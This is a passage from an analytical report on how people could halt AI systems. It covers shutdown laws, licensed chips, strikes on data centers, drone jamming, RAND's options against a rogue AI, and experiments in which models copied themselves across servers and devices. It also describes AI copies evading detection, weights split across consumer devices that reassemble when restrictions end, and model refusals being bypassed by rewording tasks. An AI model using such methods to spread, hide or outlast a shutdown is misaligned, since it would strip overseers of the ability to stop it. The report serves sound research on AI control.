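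The June withdrawal relied on export law because the United States has no law that lets officials halt a running AI system. Few other places have one. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible, but only three apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law on information services, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four apply to a service, a flow of content or a customer's right to use the system. None of the forty provides for a halt at several sites at once, and no law among them covers the servers, processors or power supply.

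In the EU, Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must build this in, and the company using the system must assign someone to oversee it. No public authority can order that person to press the button. The company must also suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the company makes that judgment itself. After a serious incident, the Act requires a report, generally within 15 days and in some cases within as few as two, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

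A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties, even if the company that trained the model still runs it. The duty to act may then pass to a firm less able to stop the system.

The European Commission has a broader power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Constantin notes that it has had this power since August 2026. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order would resemble what happened to Fable, but it would have a legal basis made for the purpose and would cover only the EU market.

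South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to exercise it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the responsible agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

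In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

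The bill went to a House subcommittee. As of early October 2026 Congress had not enacted it, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Perez points out that the bill's orders would bind the company operating the AI but not the firms that supply its computing power, and that the bill sets neither a time limit for a shutdown nor conditions for ending one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down.

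British members of parliament have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that covers AI emergencies. It would allow regulations that let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems running in them. As of May 2026, the government had not endorsed the amendment and the House of Commons had not considered it.

Such an order could stop a training run in Britain or a model that runs only there. If a service has copies in several countries, the order could have the same effect as shutting down one site, because traffic would move to data centers abroad. The minister would still need the operator or other governments to stop the copies there.

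### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to build an off switch into the processors, so that stopping an AI would not depend on its operator's consent. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips with a built-in security module that would let them run only with a valid license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically. If it refused, the chip would stop working when the current license expired, without anyone having to shut it down.

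James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip to resist tampering. Each block would independently check that a license had a genuine cryptographic signature, so disabling a few blocks would not let the chip run without a valid license. The blocks would also generate random numbers that each new license had to match, to prevent owners from reusing an old one.

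How quickly such a chip stops depends on how long a license lasts. With monthly licenses, a chip could keep running for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licenses would stop chips much faster, but a brief failure of the licensing service could then shut down chips everywhere, much as the Wuhan robotaxis apparently stopped when they lost contact with their servers. Long licenses are of little use in an emergency, but they could still make a stop last, since an owner who restarted the machines would soon need a new license.

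Whoever issues the licenses could also abuse them. A government could refuse licenses to pressure a foreign country or a political opponent, and anyone who broke into the licensing service could shut down hospitals along with everything else. Perez thinks the scheme would partly address the problem of companies judging their own systems, but says its value depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. Because each license covers a whole chip, withholding one could also stop harmless work that the chip may be doing for other customers.

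Tampering is another problem for controls built into chips, since the owner has physical possession of the chip and may have years to work on it. The Center for a New American Security says versions of these controls already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Barnett and colleagues gave such controls their lowest rating for readiness.

Chips already sold do not contain the mechanism, and the think tank says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all new ones include it. The older chips would gradually make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast from 2025 that this computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a license from today, unlicensed chips would provide about a tenth of the total after two years. They would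 still provide as much computing power as all the AI chips in use today, which is enough to run the most capable current models.

### What a stop costs other people

Anthropic withdrew Fable after only three days, so few organizations had probably come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, software that used Fable stopped working. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests to the model through Netlify, which hosts websites and apps, were failing the next morning. A sudden withdrawal would do much more damage to a hospital or bank that had built its daily work around a model for a year.

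Shutting down a data center to stop an AI also affects people who have never used that AI. A-Team Insight notes that trading systems, trade settlement, market data and compliance records may all share the same infrastructure. Stopping only the dangerous software avoids most of that harm, but the operators must already know which machines it runs on, which accounts it uses and what else depends on it. Otherwise, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and switching off unrelated services.

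People are also slower to order a shutdown when they expect it to cause damage, and this may weaken D2 more than failover does. Few of the rules address this problem. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI.

Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep the water running. He also wants the authority that orders a stop to prepare to work without the systems it may have to shut down.

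## Physical attack, power cuts and network shutdowns

Remote commands and government orders work only if the people who control a system cooperate. If an operator refuses, or has lost control of its machines, someone may have to cut the power, damage the hardware or break the network connection. Under premises R1 and R2, each robot is in one place and people can disable it there. A data center is also in one place. It is large, cannot move and usually has a known address, but its work can move to another building within minutes. A robot is small and fragile, and it can act physically only where its body is, but it may be hard to find, and there may be thousands more like it.

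### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

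IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the status messages that AWS posted as it lost two of its three availability zones in the UAE. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects hit a data center in one zone and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's electricity and generators while crews put out the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Failover worked at this stage, and within three hours most AWS services had moved their traffic to the other two zones. Customers who already ran their software in several zones were unaffected, but others sometimes had to wait for replacement machines because demand had jumped.

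The next morning another zone lost power. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, so with two down, attempts to save or retrieve data often failed. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. They also had trouble using the control console, which they would normally need to move their work elsewhere. Machines already running in the remaining zone mostly continued to work.

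A drone that struck near a data center in Bahrain damaged it and left one zone without power. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

At first, around 60 AWS services were down, according to 404 Media. Businesses that suffered outages included three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The affected services included SageMaker, which AWS customers use to train and run AI models, so the strikes probably stopped some AI systems too. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain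 and the UAE*.

AWS estimated on March 1 that recovery would take hours, and on March 2 that it would take at least a day. By April 30 it expected recovery to take several months and still listed 31 services as disrupted, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15 it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

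AWS regions elsewhere kept running, and most of the affected customers resumed work there, using backups or data they could still copy. But Christian points out that many banks, hospitals and government agencies had to wait out the outage because the law requires them to keep their data inside the country. The database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their databases in Bahrain could neither run nor move to another region.

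### What such a strike would do to an AI model

The strikes might have stopped a model for good if its weights had existed only in Bahrain, but a model that also ran in Europe would have lost some computing power and kept running. To stop that model by force, an attacker would have to disable the data centers in every region that ran it or could start running it, and some of those would probably be in countries that objected to the attack.

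Still, the strikes are evidence that physical attacks can disrupt distributed software. AWS worked around the loss of one UAE zone within hours, but losing two broke services across the region, including for customers who had followed the standard advice to spread their work over several zones. An attacker may therefore be able to halt a service that depends on a single region without destroying every machine it uses.

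Firefighters halted everything in the data center by turning off its electricity, and this matters more for policy than the drones do. An authority that can send people to a data center can do the same without a strike, provided it shuts down the generators as well as the grid connection. It can later restore power to undamaged machines. For a single building, this supports premise D3, that data-center AI cannot continue without grid power, networks and human upkeep.

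However, data centers are growing in number and may become harder to attack. Christian counts one cloud data center in the Middle East in 2018 and 18 new cloud regions, each with one or more data centers, by March 2026. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

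### Disabling one robot

Stopping one robot by force takes much less effort than stopping an AI distributed across data centers. The Unitree H2 Plus runs for about three hours on a battery, so people who cannot safely approach it may be able to lock the doors and wait for the battery to run out. A server can keep running as long as its building has power. Waiting doesn't work if a person or another robot changes the battery, or if the robot can do its damage in a minute.

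Damaging the robot is quicker. Breaking one knee joint may bring a humanoid down, although the robot may still be able to move its arms. A car is much harder for a bystander to disable. The officer on Interstate 280 slowed a Waymo car by swerving in front of it, which worked only because the car's software avoids collisions. If the software no longer did so, police would need a solid barrier or some way to wreck the car.

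These methods put people close to the machine, but jamming, which drowns out radio signals with noise, works from farther away. It can cut a robot off from a human operator or a planner on a server, and can disrupt satellite navigation. It normally leaves the motors and onboard computer intact, so the robot may carry on, or it may stop where it is, as the Wuhan taxis apparently did when they lost their connection.

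A robot that runs all its AI on board gives jammers less to interfere with, but running the AI can drain its battery sooner. This drawback may shrink if batteries or processors improve.

### Drones in the war in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides extensive evidence on how well people can stop large numbers of robots. Because human pilots steer many of the drones, the evidence is more relevant to the physical side of R2 than to how a capable AI would respond to an attempt to stop it.

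The Russian and Ukrainian armies began expanding their jamming on a large scale in late 2022, according to ThePrint, citing an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank. Most small Russian attack drones were then first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video. Most larger one-way attack drones navigated by satellite. Jammers could ground or misdirect both kinds. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* argues that Ukrainian jamming worked so well that it forced Russian developers to innovate.

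One of their solutions was the fiber-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass fiber behind it as it flies. Video and steering commands travel through the fiber instead of by radio. The Atlantic Council describes these drones as effectively unjammable, with a range of more than 30 kilometers. It says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region increasingly unsustainable over seven months of fighting, before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Russia also adopted radios that resist jamming by passing signals through a mesh of linked devices.

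Fiber has not replaced radio. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's used fiber in April 2026. One likely reason is cost. The Kyiv Independent reports that fiber-optic drones cost significantly more than radio-controlled ones and that the price of the cable has soared. The fiber can also snag or break. Fiber-optic drones still need pilots, and finding one pilot can ground every drone that pilot would have flown. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian forces hunting for Ukrainian drone operators.

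Onboard guidance removes that option too. A drone that steers by its own camera and computer needs neither a radio link nor a pilot. Jamming may still mislead it if it navigates by satellite, but otherwise people have to catch it, shoot it down or wait for its battery to run out. The kind of AI-directed robot R2 is about would probably work this way, so the early success of jamming is a poor guide to how easily people could stop it.

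Physical defenses stop most drones, but not all. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI finding that roughly one in ten Ukrainian strike drones gets through. At that rate, about 50 drones in a 500-drone attack would reach their targets.

Defenders improve with practice. Ukraine's armed forces told the RUSI researchers that nearly 70 percent of their GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. Russian air defenses had adapted, and jamming plays a significant role against weapons that combine satellite navigation with internal motion sensors. But Russia had years of war to adapt, while a city that suddenly had to stop a fleet of delivery drones would have few of these defenses. The drones, however, would not be built to get past them.

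Robots are also harder to stop in large numbers. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million domestically made FPV drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. A defender cannot fire an expensive missile at each one. Breaking Defense (2026) describes how Ukraine, facing record Russian attacks, has changed its tactics to make interception cheaper. R2 is usually true of a single robot. People may be able to disable most of a large fleet, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm the remaining machines can do.

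### RAND's three options for a rogue AI spread around the world

Cutting power to a building or shooting down a drone requires knowing where it is. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the US research organization RAND considers an emergency in which a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens catastrophe. He looks for measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, which rules out cutting power to particular data centers. He also sets aside strikes on power or computing infrastructure because they would be hard to extend worldwide.

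He examines three options: nuclear detonations in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse may stop a device briefly by forcing it to reset, or permanently by destroying it. Vermeer argues that using such a pulse would be viable only under four assumptions.

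- **The pulse damages enough electronics.** Buildings weaken it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field strength inside about tenfold, and concrete and masonry would also reduce it significantly. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off such a pulse.
- **Enough weapons are available.** The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, and a single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000. Covering a tenth of the land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 detonations. Vermeer offers this as an extreme illustration, and the number would fall if a weaker pulse or a smaller area were enough.
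- **The AI suffers more than people do.** The pulse could wreck power grids, communications and computers that people would need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Vermeer warns that the AI might recover from backups or continue through shielded robots.
- **Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.** Without communication and credible signals beforehand, the detonations would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

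The second assumption is easier to meet if people know which data centers the AI is using, because they need to cover only those places. But then they could cut the power there instead, with far less harm and less risk of nuclear war. Vermeer makes this point himself, and it means the detonations would be the best choice in very few situations.

Servers and robots would probably fail in different ways. A server inside a thick-walled building might survive the pulse but lose its electricity, because long cables pick up more energy than short ones and power lines are very long. It could then run only as long as its generators did. A robot's short wires help protect it, but outdoors it has no building to shield it. Ordinary robots might break down, reset or keep working, depending on their design. Those that survived would still need somewhere to recharge. A robot with good shielding and its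 own solar panels could outlast both the pulse and the blackout, so a pulse would be least effective against an AI that had prepared for one.

### A global internet shutdown

The goal of shutting down the internet would be to keep a rogue AI from making more copies of itself and from coordinating the copies it already had. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

The first plan would target routing, the process by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. The plan also assumes that the AI could not set up its own fast routes through smaller or private networks.

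Another option is to shut down the top level of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also connect without names by using the numerical addresses directly.

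The remaining approach is to disconnect equipment physically. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few exchange points carry much of the traffic, so disconnecting those and some important cables would probably disrupt most of it, but private links and satellites would remain. Disconnecting every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer doubts this is feasible without near-unanimous international agreement.

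Even a complete internet shutdown would not turn off any servers. Each copy of the AI could keep running on its own machine, cut off from the others, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to organize the search. People would also lose many of the systems that run finance, traffic control, public safety and critical infrastructure.

A network shutdown would cut robots off from any remote planner they rely on, but those with all their AI on board would continue operating. The shutdown could also prevent a company that controls its fleet over the internet from sending a stop command. Operators would therefore need to halt their robots and shut down their copies of the model before anyone cut the connections.

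### AI tools against a rogue AI

The AI tools are the most speculative of Vermeer's options, but he thinks they are more likely to work than the others. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and remove it from each machine.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes this ability would exist because the rogue AI would presumably already have it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after his paper appeared, which makes the assumption easier to accept.

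Digital vermin would also have to modify themselves quickly enough to compete with a capable opponent. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover it and use it against the vermin. Without a switch, people could be left with a self-copying program that they could not stop after the emergency.

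The difficulty with hunter/killer AI is making it powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI while keeping it under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to do both, since limits on its independence could make it lose. But it might have more computing power than the rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to take over scattered machines one by one.

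Hunter/killer AI could do far less damage on servers than the other options, because it could delete the rogue AI and leave the hardware and other software running. Digital vermin would also slow down everything else on the same computers. Neither tool could reach a robot that stayed offline. A tool that got into a walking robot would have to leave its balance software alone, or the robot could fall.

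Vermeer suggests combining the options. AI tools could attack the rogue AI first, and an internet shutdown could then keep any surviving copies from spreading again. Nuclear detonations would be a last resort, especially if the AI had a robust physical presence. But his warning about shielded robots applies most strongly in that case.

His more practical advice is for governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis. Much of the difficulty arises because he considered only what one country could do alone and quickly. Governments that had already agreed on a plan could each act within their own borders, for example by cutting power to the data centers involved, without attacking anyone else's infrastructure.

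## Copying software and building robots

Cutting the power to a data center or shooting down drones achieves little if replacements arrive faster than people can remove the machines. Premise R3 is that robots, unlike copies of a model, are slow to replace. This is mostly right, but robots and software differ more in how fast they can be replaced than in price.

### One more copy and one more robot

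The weights of the leading openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A file that size takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Each machine that receives the file can then pass it on.

The copy also needs suitable chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it. A terabyte of weights fills at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although newer chips hold more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two 80-gigabyte chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At the lower price, running the copy on 13 chips would cost about $780 a day.

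Unitree launched its R1 humanoid in July 2025 at about $5,900. Renting chips to run the AI copy would cost more than that after eight days, so software can cost more than a robot. But software can run on chips that already exist. Someone who loses a copy in one data center can restart it within the hour on machines rented in another, if any are free.

The replacement for a destroyed robot has to come from a warehouse or a factory. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, an average of about 15 a day. At that rate, replacing 1,000 robots would take more than two months of the company's entire output. The speed of replacement depends more on daily output than on the time needed to build one robot, because a factory works on many at once.

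R3 is much weaker for simple drones. An army that lost a thousand drones could replace them in about two hours at the rate Ukraine planned to buy them in 2025. But people run the factories and supply the parts, so they could stop production. A rogue AI would need their cooperation, or a way to make drones without them.

### Experiments with self-copying

An operator can start new copies of its own model at any time. Stopping an AI permanently is harder if it can copy itself, without anyone telling it to, onto machines its developer doesn't control.

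In April 2025, the best AI models still could not copy themselves and keep the copies running. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits self-copying into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines, and continuing to run there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. On 15 of those groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the tests, cautioned that even a model that passed all of them might not be able to carry out all the steps in sequence.

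A year later, several models did manage it in an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Air and colleagues prompted each model to take over a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI there, along with the agent program and its instructions. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The researchers tested four Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published, and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

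| Model | Weights it copied | Successes in runs where it did not refuse | All runs, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 82 |
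| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 127 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 50 |

The researchers gave the closed models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead of their own, which stay on their companies' servers, where an agent working through the public service cannot reach them. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can set up somebody else's model, and it would have to steal its own weights from Anthropic before it could copy itself.

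Leaving out refusals also makes the results look stronger. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 times, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 19 percent to 7 percent. But refusals offer limited protection, because the researchers could get around them by describing the task differently, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

In a separate test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It installed a copy of itself on a server in the United States. That copy installed another in Finland, which installed a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. By then, shutting down the Canadian server would not have stopped the other three.

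The targets were much easier than most real servers. Each had one simple weakness and no active defenses, and the prompt told the model where to find the weakness. All of them had enough computing power to run the model, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory.

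The models were following instructions when they spread. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the success rate on its self-copying tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. This is reassuring about rogue AI but not about misuse, because a person could give a model the same instructions.

The ability is improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed stronger models since.

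### Other ways to get hardware

An AI copy that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and tested it on a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. The worm planned its attack on each new target using openly available language models, which it ran on the machines it had already taken over, so an additional infection cost the attacker nothing. Because the worm didn't rely on a commercial AI service, no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

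Software could also earn the money it needs to run and copy itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes agents that earn money by distributing files, use it to rent more servers and install new agents there. After a person starts the first agent, the rest are supposed to survive and multiply without help. The tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace, so no real company could have refused to rent to an agent. Companies that rent out servers could block such agents by checking customers' identities, but only if they all did so.

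The most ambitious proposal does without data centers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes how they split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes ran the model at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take more than 40 minutes.

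The researchers set up those boxes themselves. To test spreading, they placed an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials and onto seven in the other. As in Palisade's tests of closed models, it installed a different model rather than a copy of itself. The model it installed here was much smaller, with 8 billion parameters.

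Small models could do many of the individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up the software rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, which suggests that a population of copies could also get better as it spreads.

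Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers launched the agents with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are fair criticisms of any claim that such a worm could spread today, but they matter less for the narrower finding that an AI can get a model running on hardware it has not seen before. A 9-billion-parameter model did this on eight of nine types of device.

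### Whether anyone would notice

A large language model can take up a terabyte, which is a lot of data to move in secret. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because its size makes it expensive to store and run, though he allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this. He makes the argument in one sentence of his introduction and did not test it. His experiments tested whether language models can reproduce and evolve, and most used tiny models that he could retrain in every generation.

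Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves traces, such as large transfers and unusual activity on the chips, but doubt that defenders would recognize them in time. AI companies and their customers move models between servers every day, and the agents in the experiment varied how they transferred the files and set up each copy. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. According to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

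Which view is right probably depends on where the copying happens. A developer that monitors all traffic leaving its servers has a good chance of noticing a terabyte going to an unknown address. A cloud provider would find it much harder to spot the same file among thousands of legitimate ones. Noticing one transfer also doesn't reveal how many others have already succeeded.

Hintze also points out that copies of a weights file are exact, so they do not evolve as living things do. This may help defenders, who could use one copy to search for identical files elsewhere. The method works until someone compresses, encrypts or retrains the model, which changes the file.

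### The chance of finding every copy

If searchers find each of *n* copies independently with probability *p*, the probability that they find all of them is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.99, the chance of finding every copy is about 37 percent for 100 copies and about 0.004 percent for 1,000.

If people disable 99,000 of 100,000 robots, the remaining 1,000 may still kill people, but their number limits the harm they can do, and they cannot rebuild the fleet without a factory. Disabling most of the robots therefore removes most of the danger. With software that can copy itself, shutting down the last of 100 copies may matter as much as shutting down the first 99, because one surviving copy can become 100 again as soon as it has access to enough computers.

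The 37 percent figure assumes that each copy is found or missed independently of the others, which is unlikely. Copies often share an owner, a cloud provider or a method of hiding, so one provider's records might reveal all of them, or one good hiding place might conceal them all. If searchers always found either every copy or none, the chance of finding them all would be 99 percent instead of 37. If copies only tend to be found or missed together, the chance is between those two figures.

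Some copies will also be harder to find than others. Ninety-nine might be running in known data centers while one sits on a disconnected drive in someone's desk. The chance of finding every copy can't be higher than the chance of finding the best-hidden one. An adversary needs only one good hiding place, so the formula may overestimate the chance of finding every copy after a deliberate escape attempt, even if it underestimates that chance after an accident.

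### When removal outpaces copying

The calculation above treats the number of copies as fixed. If the copies are still multiplying, let *r* be the rate at which each copy produces new ones and *s* the rate at which people remove them. Starting from *N* copies, the number after time *t* is *N*e^((*r* − *s*)*t*). The number falls only if *s* is greater than *r*.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to double in number every few days. If it doubles every three days, its growth rate *r* is about 0.23 per day. Defenders who remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per day would take around 100 days to reduce 1,000 copies to about one. At a rate of 0.2, the number of copies would keep growing.

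Mandiant's 10-day median is a rough guide to how quickly defenders might remove copies. If they removed each copy as soon as they detected it, half the copies would last longer than 10 days and *s* would be about 0.07. The worm would still double roughly every four days. This estimate favors the defenders, since Mandiant's figure comes from companies and few households monitor their television boxes.

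Defenders can also lower *r* by repairing the weakness that a worm exploits, which protects machines it has not yet reached. Even without repairs, growth slows as the worm runs out of suitable targets. A model that needs expensive chips would reach that limit sooner than one that runs on a television box. The formula best describes the early spread, before these limits take effect.

For a robot, *r* is normally zero, which is equivalent to R3. If nobody adds robots, the fleet shrinks however slowly people disable them. A working factory adds a fixed number each day, but those robots don't build more robots. If it supplies 15 a day and people disable a tenth of the fleet each day, the fleet settles at 150 and stays there until someone closes the factory.

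### Proving that no copy is left

Even searchers who have found every copy may not know it, because searching known machines can't prove that there isn't another copy elsewhere. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

Part of the difficulty is that training produces many copies of a model before anyone releases it. Companies spread instances of the weights across different chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but Barnett points out that someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer already has the machines.

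Barnett writes about agreements between rival governments. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to convince the others that it had, and they would have reason to keep their own models in case it was lying. The problem is worse for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because no list of the copies exists. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from its own machine.

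Robots are much easier to count than copies of software. A maker knows roughly how many it has built, and serial numbers and sales records show where many of them went. Inspectors can look at a wrecked robot and be sure it will not work again. A few robots may be missing, but people know how many they are looking for, whereas with software the number of copies, *n*, may be unknown.

A stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. If governments cannot prove that a model is gone, they can try to control every machine able to run it. Barnett warns that this would mean monitoring even small groups of chips, and that it would be far cheaper never to train such a model.

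### Turning systems back on

Hidden copies also make it harder to decide when to end a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. Cutting the power or the network only contains the AI. If people restore either while copies remain, the danger returns to nearly its earlier level.

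Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices before a shutdown. A small program on the network monitors the news, and when it finds reports that the restrictions are ending, it reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt written in advance. Nobody has demonstrated this, and he concedes that the computation and delays might be excessive. A simpler failure is more likely, in which a server that held a copy restarts and loads the same software as before.

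As a simple precaution, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until operators have verified that the threat is gone. He also thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than in the initial emergency, because searching machines for the rogue AI takes time and does not immediately cut it off from power or computers.

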